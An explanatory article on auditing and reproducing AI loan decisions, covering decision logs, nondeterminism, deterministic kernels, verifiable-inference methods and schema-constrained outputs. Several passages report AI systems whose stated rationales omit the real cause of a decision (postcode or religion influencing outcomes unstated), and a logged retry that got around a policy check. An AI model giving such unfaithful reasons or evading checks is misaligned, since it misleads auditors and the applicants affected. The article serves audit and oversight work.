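# Auditing and reproducing AI decisions: typed outputs, decision logs and whether stated reasons are the true cause

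## Four questions to ask about a past AI decision

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then signs. When someone disputes a decision, an auditor has to establish what the system did and whether it should have done so. Auditors have long done this for accounts and ordinary software, where they can usually find the answer in the records and program code. Many recent AI systems also write a reason for each decision, but that reason is itself an output of the system and may not be what produced the decision.

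Suppose that a lender uses a language model to process applications for personal loans. One application gives an income of 31,000 euros a year, debt payments that take 42% of that income, 14 months in the current job, and a postcode. The model returns three fields:

- decision: "decline"
- reason code: "DEBT_RATIO"
- rationale: "The applicant's debt payments are too high relative to income."

A reason code is a reason that the system picks from a fixed list. The lender's written policy caps debt payments at 40% of income, or 45% for applicants with at least 24 months in their job. It also forbids any use of the postcode in the decision, since the form asks for it only for mailing letters. The decision record is everything the lender stores about this one decision (the application, the model version, the settings and the three fields).

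The applicant complains, and someone at the lender opens the record with four questions.

What happened? The answer is a sequence of events: what text the model received, which model version processed it, what the model returned, and what the lender's software did next.

Would the same input give the same decision again? The lender checks by running the model a second time on the recorded input, which is called re-execution. If the second run gives "approve", the refusal was partly due to chance.

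Did the decision follow the lender's rules? The applicant's debt payments are 42% of income, above the 40% cap. The lender would raise the cap for someone with 24 months in their job, but the applicant has only 14, so the policy calls for a decline.

What caused the decision? The model had four facts about the applicant, and any of them may have determined the outcome. The usual test is an intervention, in which an investigator changes one fact, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision changes.

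### How a language model produces a decision

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model computes the probability that each possible token, which is a word or part of a word, comes next. Software selects a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one. The text the model predicts from is called the context. For the loan, the context holds the lender's instructions, the application, and every token the model has produced so far. The order of the fields therefore matters. When the model starts on the rationale, the word "decline" is already in its context, so it writes a likely continuation of a refusal.

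The probabilities come from a neural network, which is made up of many small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed during training and passes on a result. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, differ with every input. A lender's software ordinarily keeps none of them. If the postcode pushed the decision towards "decline", it did so through the activations. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the network and inspect it. Others keep the weights private and let customers reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. A lender that rents one of these closed-weight models generally sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

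Chance enters when software selects the token. Say that, at the point where the decision field opens, the model gives "decline" a probability of 0.70 and "approve" 0.30, with each word a single token. Software can always take the likelier one, which is greedy decoding, and every run then gives "decline". It can also sample, that is, draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then about three runs in ten end in "approve". A setting called the temperature, T, regulates how far the draw favours the likelier token. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives the formula:

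P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

Here s(w) is the raw score the network assigns to token w, and the sum runs over all tokens. If T = 1 gives the probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 above, T = 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and T = 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. A lender who wants consistent decisions will set the temperature low, but even at zero, small differences in a busy server's arithmetic can change which token is chosen when the scores are nearly equal.

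Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such "reasoning" systems have become mainstream since January 2025. For the loan, a trace might cover the income, the debt ratio above 40% and the short time in the job. The trace consists of tokens, like the rest of the output, and becomes part of the context, so it can affect the decision that follows. But it does not record the activations, and a factor can affect the decision without appearing in the trace.

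A model becomes an agent when the surrounding software lets it call tools, meaning other programs, and act on what they return. An agent at the lender might request a credit report, calculate the debt ratio and email the refusal to the applicant. The question "What happened?" then covers the whole chain of calls, including any that failed and ran again.

### How the answers come apart

Suppose the lender runs the original application a hundred times with greedy decoding and gets "decline" every time. An investigator then changes only the postcode, to one across town, and gets "approve" all hundred times. The original decision was repeatable and consistent with the debt cap, but it depended on the postcode. The reason code is still accurate, because the applicant's debt payments do exceed the cap. A lower debt ratio might also have led to approval, in which case both the debt ratio and the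 postcode were causes, and the rationale mentions only the debt ratio.

The lender's policy in this example contains two kinds of rule. The debt cap concerns the outcome, so anyone can check it against the record. The ban on using the postcode concerns the cause of the decision, and comparing the record with the policy will not alone reveal a breach of that ban.

With sampling at T = 1, the recorded run declined the loan, as the policy requires, but about three in ten re-runs approve it. The system therefore does not follow the policy reliably, even though the recorded decision did.

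A decision can also be wrong when the stated reason is its true cause. Suppose the debt payments are lowered to 38%, but the model's context contains an outdated policy document with a cap of 35%. The model declines the application and returns DEBT_RATIO. An intervention on the debt figure confirms that the debt ratio caused the refusal, but the lender's current policy does not allow that refusal.

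The record of what happened can be incomplete even when every stored field is correct. For example, the connection might drop after a first call returned "approve", and the software might try again and keep only the second answer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the log of an office agent that sends an email containing customer data. The log shows the database query and the email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft and a person had approved the altered one. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the check.

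The postcode example is invented, but researchers have found similar behaviour in real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Both answers discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one called it an insurmountable concern and the other said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a justification.

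A single flipped pair proves little, because the model answered each version only once and either answer could have changed by chance. The evidence is the imbalance between the two directions of flips across thousands of pairs, which shows a tendency of the model but not what decided any one application. The edits are also a weakness, because another language model wrote them, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed more than the attribute being tested.

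### Accountability, auditability and the audit

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. The audit is the examination itself. A lender can audit a system every quarter and still learn very little if the system does not provide that evidence.

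Assigning responsibility is hard even with good evidence. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm in systems of several agents, builds on Matthias's observation that learning systems create a gap between a harm and anyone accountable for it. For the loan, those responsible could include the developer that trained the model and the engineer who passed the postcode to it. *AUDITA* also distinguishes the audit of a system, which covers its documentation, monitoring and governance, from the audit of an event. The complaint about the loan needs an event audit, because a system audit can reveal a pattern across many people without settling any one person's case. For example, the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and found bias against defendants of colour.

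Who examines the decision also matters. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based. Internal audit teams can help developers improve a system, but outsiders tend not to find their work credible, partly because the results rarely leave the company. External auditors are more independent, but they depend on the documentation and logs the company can show them. Verma and colleagues also distinguish auditability from explainability. They consider explainability helpful, but an auditor can evaluate a system against a standard even if no one can explain how it works inside.

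An auditor can check a rule only if the record holds the facts the rule depends on. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor compares a record with a rule: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record lacks the information to tell. One missing field is enough to cause the third result. If the loan record left out the 14 months, an auditor could not tell whether a decline at 42% was correct, because the cap depends on time in the job. This would be true even if the record held thousands of other entries. The trade publication TechTarget similarly notes that a dashboard for business software can show that an agent completed a step, but cannot prove that the agent should have completed it.

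Nian and colleagues want systems to record actions that matter to policy, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, but not the model's internal states. That boundary is sensible for establishing who did what. They also argue that interpretability depends largely on how fully the record captures each action. The loan is a counterexample, because its record can be complete in every field, including the full rationale, and still contain nothing about the influence of the postcode.

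### The auditability principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 Singapore hosted the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The exchange produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in July. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of leading AI developers and government safety institutes. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, auditability, is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards.

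Under the guidance, developers of agents should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log reasoning traces, including how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Users should get an interface for inspecting what the agent did on their behalf. Companies that deploy agents have to protect the logs so that tampering leaves evidence, and monitor them for incidents. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

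These expectations have no legal force. The contributors present the Consensus as a scientific document, not a policy one, and call the companion report's findings exploratory. Developers also differ on how much reasoning to log. Google's published approach to secure agents, which the companion report cites as an example, calls for logging intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible.

A lender that followed the guidance would find the dropped connection and the second call in its logs, and probably the outdated policy document too. The postcode's influence is harder to capture. A trace may contain a sentence about which information mattered, and a well-protected log will preserve that sentence exactly, but it is text the model generated, not a measurement of the influence. The companion report mentions this difficulty under a separate principle, legibility, which concerns whether people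 can understand an agent's decisions. It cites Anthropic research suggesting that reasoning traces are not always faithful, meaning they do not always correctly report what caused the decision.

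## Running a decision again: why outputs differ and how to check them

The lender's second question was whether the same application would get the same decision again. A second run can reach the same decision in different words, or repeat the wording while the numbers behind it differ. An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as a match before running anything.

### Four grades of reproducibility

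| Grade | What has to match | Audit it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every number the network computes, including the scores behind each token | Checking that a provider ran the model and settings it claims |
| Identical tokens | The whole text, word for word | Establishing what the system wrote about someone |
| Identical decision | The decision field, whatever the wording around it | Handling one person's complaint |
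| Identical distribution | The share of each outcome over many runs | Testing whether the system follows a policy reliably, or whether an update changed it |

If the software selects tokens the same way each time, two runs with identical bits will produce identical tokens and therefore the same decision. But the same decision doesn't guarantee identical tokens or bits, because a second run on the loan might produce a differently worded rationale and still result in a decline.

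A single run can't show how often the model makes each decision. If the model declines the loan 70% of the time, it will usually decline it between 61 and 79 times in a hundred runs. That many runs would therefore reveal a drop from 70% to 50%, but would often miss a drop to 65%.

An exact repeat is possible even with sampling, because the software draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. A lender that records the seed can aim for identical tokens at any temperature. But rerunning the model with that seed can hide how much chance contributed. A model that approves the loan in three runs out of ten will decline it every time under a seed that led to "decline". To learn how close the decision was, the auditor also has to try other seeds.

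Replay steps through a past run using its recorded model and tool outputs, whereas re-execution computes those outputs again. Replay shows an investigator what happened at each step, in order. It can't test whether the decision is reproducible, because it produces no new outputs to compare with the recorded ones.

Suppose the lender's agent requested a credit report and then emailed the refusal. Replay displays the stored report and email. Full re-execution requests a new report and, unless someone has disabled the email tool, sends the applicant a second refusal. An auditor can combine the two by rerunning the model with the recorded tool results. This works until the model makes a call it did not make the first time, because the log contains no result for that call.

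### Why temperature 0 does not suffice

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) involves no random draw and so needs no seed, but its outputs still vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the last digits of 1253.4 do not fit. The order of addition then affects the result:

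(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model does long additions like this in every layer.

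The operations a language model uses to produce text generally add numbers in a fixed order, so long as the size of the job stays the same. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab quotes and disputes a common explanation for why the order would change between two runs of the same request. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives that explanation, which is that a GPU computes many partial sums at once and adds them in whichever order they finish.

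A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, divide their work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute one request's whole sum. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits a single sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Other customers' data never enter the applicant's sums, but the number of other requests affects how the kernel computes them. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

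Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the leading token is well ahead of the next. They can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked a different word.

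The chosen word then becomes part of the context for everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then in batches of varying size. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to generate 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 distinct texts. The most frequent appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

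Queens is part of New York City, so at that point the completions differed in wording but hardly in content. The experiment also used a single open-ended prompt, so it does not show how often a yes-or-no decision would flip. Yuan and colleagues come closer to measuring this because they scored the final answers. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for a model of similar size that wrote no long reasoning trace.

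Those figures are for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for significant digits, and with it the reasoning model's deviation fell to 5.74 points. With the 32-bit format FP32, it fell to zero. The small problem set exaggerates the swings, but some of the models' answers evidently changed along with their wording.

The order of the loan output affects the risk that a rerun changes the decision. The model returns the decision field first, so there is little earlier text in which a near-tie between tokens could change what follows. The decision would flip only if "decline" and "approve" were nearly tied. If the lender has the model write a reasoning trace first, a change to any one of several hundred tokens can lead to a different argument and perhaps a different decision. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism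 Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the reasoning models in Yuan and colleagues' study diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

### Making runs repeat exactly

The direct remedy is to write kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. These kernels are slower because they forgo some GPU optimisations. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, took 26 seconds. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code.

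Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a deterministic mode that reduced throughput by 24% to 36% in Gond and colleagues' offline tests. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication alone can be up to 36.2 times slower than the standard kind. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), claims batch invariance throughout its model, with a slowdown in text generation that it calls negligible. These estimates measure different things, and DeepSeek wrote its kernels for its own model, so a lender would have to measure the slowdown on the model and server it uses.

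Gond and colleagues object that every customer in the batch pays the price, including those who have no need to repeat anything. They ran eleven requests together, only one of which required a reproducible answer. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode and about 415 in its deterministic mode. Their alternative, LLM-42, works in three steps:

1. Decode. The model generates a run of tokens, for example 64, at full speed and in whatever batch the server happens to have.
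2. Verify. The same model recomputes those tokens in a single pass whose size never changes, with dummy tokens filling any gap. Because the size is fixed, the order of addition is fixed too.
3. Roll back. If the two versions agree, the software releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens up to the last match, adds the verifier's own next token, discards the rest and resumes from there.

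The software also replaces the fast run's stored intermediate results with those from the verification pass, because rounding differences could otherwise remain after a successful check and affect a later token. Each verification adds at least one settled token, so the process cannot get stuck.

In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. The model had to recompute 6.81% extra tokens when the software checked 32 at a time, and 46.41% when it checked 256. When the software verified several requests together and every request was marked as reproducible, the worst workload needed 10.97%. A lender could mark its loan decisions as reproducible and leave its customer-service chat unmarked.

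Other researchers keep the standard kernels and control the shape of the batch. CoRun pads batches to a fixed size. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the runs it compares, but gives no guarantee across different batch sizes. *Vosti* (2026) uses formal verification, a mathematical proof about the serving software made in advance under stated assumptions about the kernels.

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode of its own, which an operator switches on with a single setting. The documentation page vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels it a beta feature and warns that it may reduce performance. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from a certain generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have validated it for a list of open-weight models that includes DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When an operator divides a model among several GPUs, the guarantee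 fails for certain data sizes, though none of the validated models use them. A customer who rents a closed-weight model cannot switch the mode on, because the provider controls the server.

Even with batch invariance, a different GPU model or software version can produce different numbers. Greater precision makes flips rarer but cannot rule them out. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. *Accelerating the Mitigation* reports that LayerCast cut divergence to under 3.4% of problems and used 34% less memory than running everything in 32 bits.

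### Checking an output without an exact match

An auditor will often have different hardware from the provider, and a strict comparison would then flag honest runs as false. The auditor can instead check, token by token, whether the model would have selected the recorded output. To do this, the auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together and reads its scores at every position in one pass, without generating new text. A near-tie early in the answer doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison, because each score is based on the recorded words before it, even where the model would have chosen different ones.

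One pass also takes less computation than generating the answer. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 1% of the original computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain, with throughput three to five times higher than in generation. For the loan decision, the saving would be small under either estimate, because most of the text is the application and the lender's instructions, which the model has to process both times.

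Karvonen and colleagues' first method, Token-DiFR, uses the recorded seed. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token w with the largest s(w) + T · g(w)

Here s(w) is the score and T is the temperature, as in the previous section's formula, and g(w) is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. This method selects each token with the same probability as that formula. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the noise exactly, so any disagreement between the provider and the auditor must come from the scores.

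Suppose the loan model runs at T = 1 and gives "decline" a score of 2.0 and "approve" 1.5, for probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38. The recorded seed produces noise of 0.3 for "decline" and 0.6 for "approve", which makes the totals 2.3 and 2.1, so the auditor expects "decline". If the log contains "approve", the entry can be genuine only if the gap between the two scores differed by more than 0.2 between the original run and the auditor's.

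To judge whether an error of that size is believable, the auditor first measures how much runs differ on trusted machines. If they almost never differ by more than 0.05, the entry needs another explanation, such as a different model, a wrong seed or an altered log. An auditor without the seed would have no reason to suspect the entry, because the model approves this application 38% of the time.

The check is unreliable if the lender picks the seed, because it could keep trying seeds until the model gives the answer the lender wants. In this example, it would need fewer than three attempts on average to get "approve". *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore defines verifiable inference with a seed that the server did not choose.

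Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models, with about a million tokens for each set-up. Some set-ups were honest but ran on different GPUs, while others contained a deliberate fault, such as weights compressed to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but less exact. Honest providers and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. The researchers measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, with false alarms limited to 1%. Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. A subtler fault, lower precision in the model's stored intermediate results, usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

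The method worked less well when the honest machines used different hardware. On one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the variation between two types of GPU was large enough to hide a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The method also detected that change when the hardware matched.

The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations. As the model runs, the provider uses a random projection to compress the thousands of activations at a token position into a short list of numbers, and stores that list as a fingerprint. The auditor recomputes the fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. Activations contain far more detail than a choice of word, so two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. But the fingerprints do not verify that the model chose the tokens, so a provider could write "decline" by hand, run the correct model over that text and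 store matching fingerprints. The method also works only for decisions where the provider saved fingerprints at the time.

Both methods are best at finding faults that affect everything a server produces, because evidence accumulates over many tokens. The loan decision is only one token, but if it conflicts with the auditor's calculation by a wide margin, that is strong evidence that something went wrong. If the two totals are almost equal, the auditor cannot say which decision a fault-free run would have given. The lender still learns that the decision was close, which may be reason enough to have a person review the application.

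### Exact re-execution, commitments and proofs

Some providers want to give outsiders firmer evidence than a statistical test provides. The methods for doing this differ greatly in the resources they require, and also in what a successful check shows.

The most literal approach is to fix the entire computing environment so that a second run must match the first bit for bit. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that does this. Each request specifies the software package, GPU type, driver version, token selection rules and seed. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and output, with a signed receipt containing their hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that almost certainly change if the data changes. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited period. If someone does, a group of verifiers repeats the run inside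 protected hardware and compares the bytes. If the output does not match, the operator loses money it had deposited.

A successful check establishes that the stated model produces the recorded output from the stated input in that environment. It adds little work in ordinary operation, because nobody repeats a run unless there is a dispute, and the company says its deterministic kernels run at 95% to 98% of the speed of the standard ones. In its own tests, 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs all matched, but none matched between H100s and the older A100s. The hash in those tests covered the model's scores as well as its text, and the scores differed by around one part in ten million. The 0% match rate therefore means that the results were never bit-for-bit identical, and does not show how often the words or decisions changed. The company also traced some mismatches to faulty memory chips and fixed them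 by turning on error correction.

A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor check a run without repeating all of it. While the model runs, the provider computes a short code that depends on all of the model's activations. This code is often the root of a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing the values in groups, then hashing the hashes until only one remains. Once the provider has handed over the root, it cannot change any value without detection. The auditor can later choose a few values to see and check that they fit both the root and the model's arithmetic.

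Commitments take very little time to make and check. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a full run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. The evidence for one spot check was about 3.4 megabytes, and verifying it took 12.44 milliseconds. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues report less than 1% extra time for both the provider and the verifier.

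The commitment proves only that the stored values have not changed since the provider made it. The spot checks test whether the provider computed those values correctly, but they can miss errors in parts they don't sample. Baser and colleagues therefore call their guarantee of correct output statistical. They add that the commitment checks do not establish provenance.

A cryptographic proof of inference covers every step of the computation. The provider proves that the output follows from the prompt and from weights it has committed to, and the auditor can verify the proof without having the weights or running the model. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof. *Towards Verifiable AI* reports that zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, needed 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that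 proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days.

That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Solberg's system proves a whole sequence at once, and took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Proving the sequence still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, but cost only about 6.4 cents. Solberg puts the gain over zkLLM at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token. The proof is large, at 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights.

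Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic that works on a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 Maverick. By default, a proof covers only one token, the greedy choice after a 1,024-token text, and the system does not check sampling. This is a serious gap for long answers, but a proof could cover the one token that gives a lender's decision if the lender uses greedy decoding and the application and instructions are short enough.

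Both systems avoid rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. In Solberg's test on ordinary text, this version's first choice of token matched the usual 16-bit version's in 86.3% of positions. A lender would therefore have to use the whole-number version from the start, because it could not later produce a proof for a decision that the ordinary version had made.

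For most lenders, the choice of method depends on who has access to the weights. If the auditor can get them, re-execution is simple and takes little compute, and Token-DiFR with a recorded seed can account for differences in hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation when the developer will not share its weights and the auditor will not take the developer's word. All of these methods show that a particular computation took place, so an approval based on a forged payslip would still pass them.

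### What defeats re-execution in practice

Complaints can arrive months or years after a decision, when the model may no longer be available. Developers of closed-weight models withdraw old versions as new ones replace them. Once a version is withdrawn, the lender can replay the recorded run but cannot re-execute it. Running the application through a newer version would test a different system. With an open-weight model, the lender can keep its own copy of the weights. To re-execute the run, it also needs the serving software and, for bit-for-bit identical output, a working GPU of the original type.

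A model can also change while its name stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues describe two cases. The developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2 compared the versions that different companies served and found that some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools. At Anthropic, a fault in the serving software went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from selecting the most likely tokens, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A record containing only the model's name would not reveal such a fault.

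A lender can watch for such changes by sending the same test applications at regular intervals. With an open-weight model, it can compare the answers with those of a trusted copy, as Karvonen and colleagues did for several companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. With a closed model, it can only compare new answers with old ones, which works only if someone collected enough answers before the change.

Many systems also retrieve documents while they work, and those documents can change. In the previous section, an outdated policy with a 35% cap led the model to refuse an applicant whose debt payments took 38% of income. If the lender replaces that policy before the audit, the re-run will retrieve the current one, with its 40% cap, and approve the loan. The auditor might then attribute the refusal to chance, although the system would have refused every time with the old document. An EigenAI request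 can include a Merkle root for retrieved documents and tool outputs, so that later substitutions can be detected. But a lost document cannot be recovered from this hash, so the decision log must also include the text.

Tools cause the same problem because their results can change over time. A credit report requested today includes payments and debts from after the refusal. Or suppose a tool calculates the applicant's time in the job from the starting date. It returned 14 months for the original decision, and a year later it returns 26. The applicant now qualifies for the higher cap of 45%, so debt payments at 42% of income are no longer grounds for refusal. The model, the weights and the application are unchanged, yet a correct re-run gives the opposite decision. Giving the model the recorded tool results, instead of calling the tools again, avoids this problem.

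Suppose the lender has dealt with all of this, and a hundred re-runs of the original application match the refusal bit for bit. The auditor can now rule out sampling and server load as the reason for the refusal, but not the postcode, which was the same in every run. Re-running a decision can therefore reproduce it exactly without explaining it. Reproducibility still helps if the auditor then changes the postcode and gets a different decision, because server noise can be ruled out as the cause.

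## Typed outputs: what a fixed format guarantees

Comparing a hundred re-runs is easy when each one puts its decision in the same place. The loan model does this because the lender requires a typed output, which must fit a structure declared in a schema. The schema names the fields, gives each one a type, such as text or a whole number, and can list the permitted values. Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that puts named values between braces.

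### From schema to permitted tokens

A lender could describe the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. That often fails. In *The Format Tax* (2026), only 55.7% of outputs had the right format when the prompt merely asked for it. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by forbidding every next token that would break it. Software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that can produce every valid output and nothing else. A simplified grammar for the loan is:

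output → { "decision": D, "reason_code": R, "rationale": text }

D → "approve" or "decline"

R → "DEBT_RATIO", "SHORT_EMPLOYMENT" or "LOW_INCOME"

Before each token, the software takes three steps:

1. Parse. A parser compares the output so far with the grammar and works out what can come next. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, give the example of a simple JSON object. After the opening brace, the only valid characters are a quotation mark, which starts a field name, and a closing brace, which leaves the object empty.
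2. Mask. The software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
3. Rescale. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

For a permitted token w, the new probability is:

P′(w) = P(w) / Z

Z is the total probability the model assigned to the permitted tokens before masking. The software then selects a token as usual, using the new probabilities.

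Parsing takes work because tokens do not line up with the grammar's units. A single token can contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field name, so the software has to check the whole vocabulary at every step. Better software has reduced the delay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that enforcing a schema in a recent version of vLLM slowed two 8-billion-parameter models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

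Masking also requires the model's token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that OpenAI's customers could not use the method because OpenAI did not give them those probabilities. Providers now apply the mask themselves. *Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that comments on students' essays, sends OpenAI a schema with each request and receives an object that fits the schema. A lender can do the same with a closed-weight model but may never learn the value of Z.

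Even enforced schemas sometimes fail. In *The Format Tax*, enforcement raised compliance only to 92.2%. A model can, for example, reach its length limit before it closes the last brace. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs fell from 86.9% to 80.8% when the provider was asked to enforce the schema. The lender should therefore validate every output when it arrives.

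### Checks the lender can automate

With typed records, software can find every refusal in a year's log without interpreting a sentence. It can calculate the share of refusals that cite DEBT_RATIO and compare it between months or model versions. With free text, someone would first have to decide whether "we are unable to proceed at this time" is a refusal. A second model could make that decision, but it would add its own errors.

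The lender can also check combinations of fields against its policy. A short program could flag every DEBT_RATIO refusal where the applicant's debt payments were below the cap, and every approval at 42% for someone with only 14 months in their job. The schema would accept both, because each field contains a permitted value.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that take orders, recommends putting such a program between the model and any transaction. A schema can ensure that a quantity is a whole number, but the program has to check whether the order makes sense. If that check fails on a field that matters for safety, the system should ask the customer rather than repair the value itself. *Prober.ai* includes a similar check. Its server discards any quotation in the model's output that does not appear word for word in the student's essay. A lender could check the figures in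 a rationale against the application in the same way.

### Options missing from the schema

Suppose the lender's instructions mention three possible outcomes, and at the decision field the model gives "decline" a probability of 0.30, "approve" 0.20 and "refer to a person" 0.50. The schema permits only the first two. Z is then 0.50, and the rescaled probabilities are:

decline: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

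approve: 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

Greedy decoding would have referred the application to a person without the mask, but with the mask it declines the loan every time. The record contains a valid decision, and if the lender stores the rescaled probability, the model appears to have favoured refusal by a clear margin. The output doesn't show that half the probability was on an option the schema left out. An auditor could see this if the lender stored Z with the decision, since a low value means that the mask removed most of what the model was likely to write.

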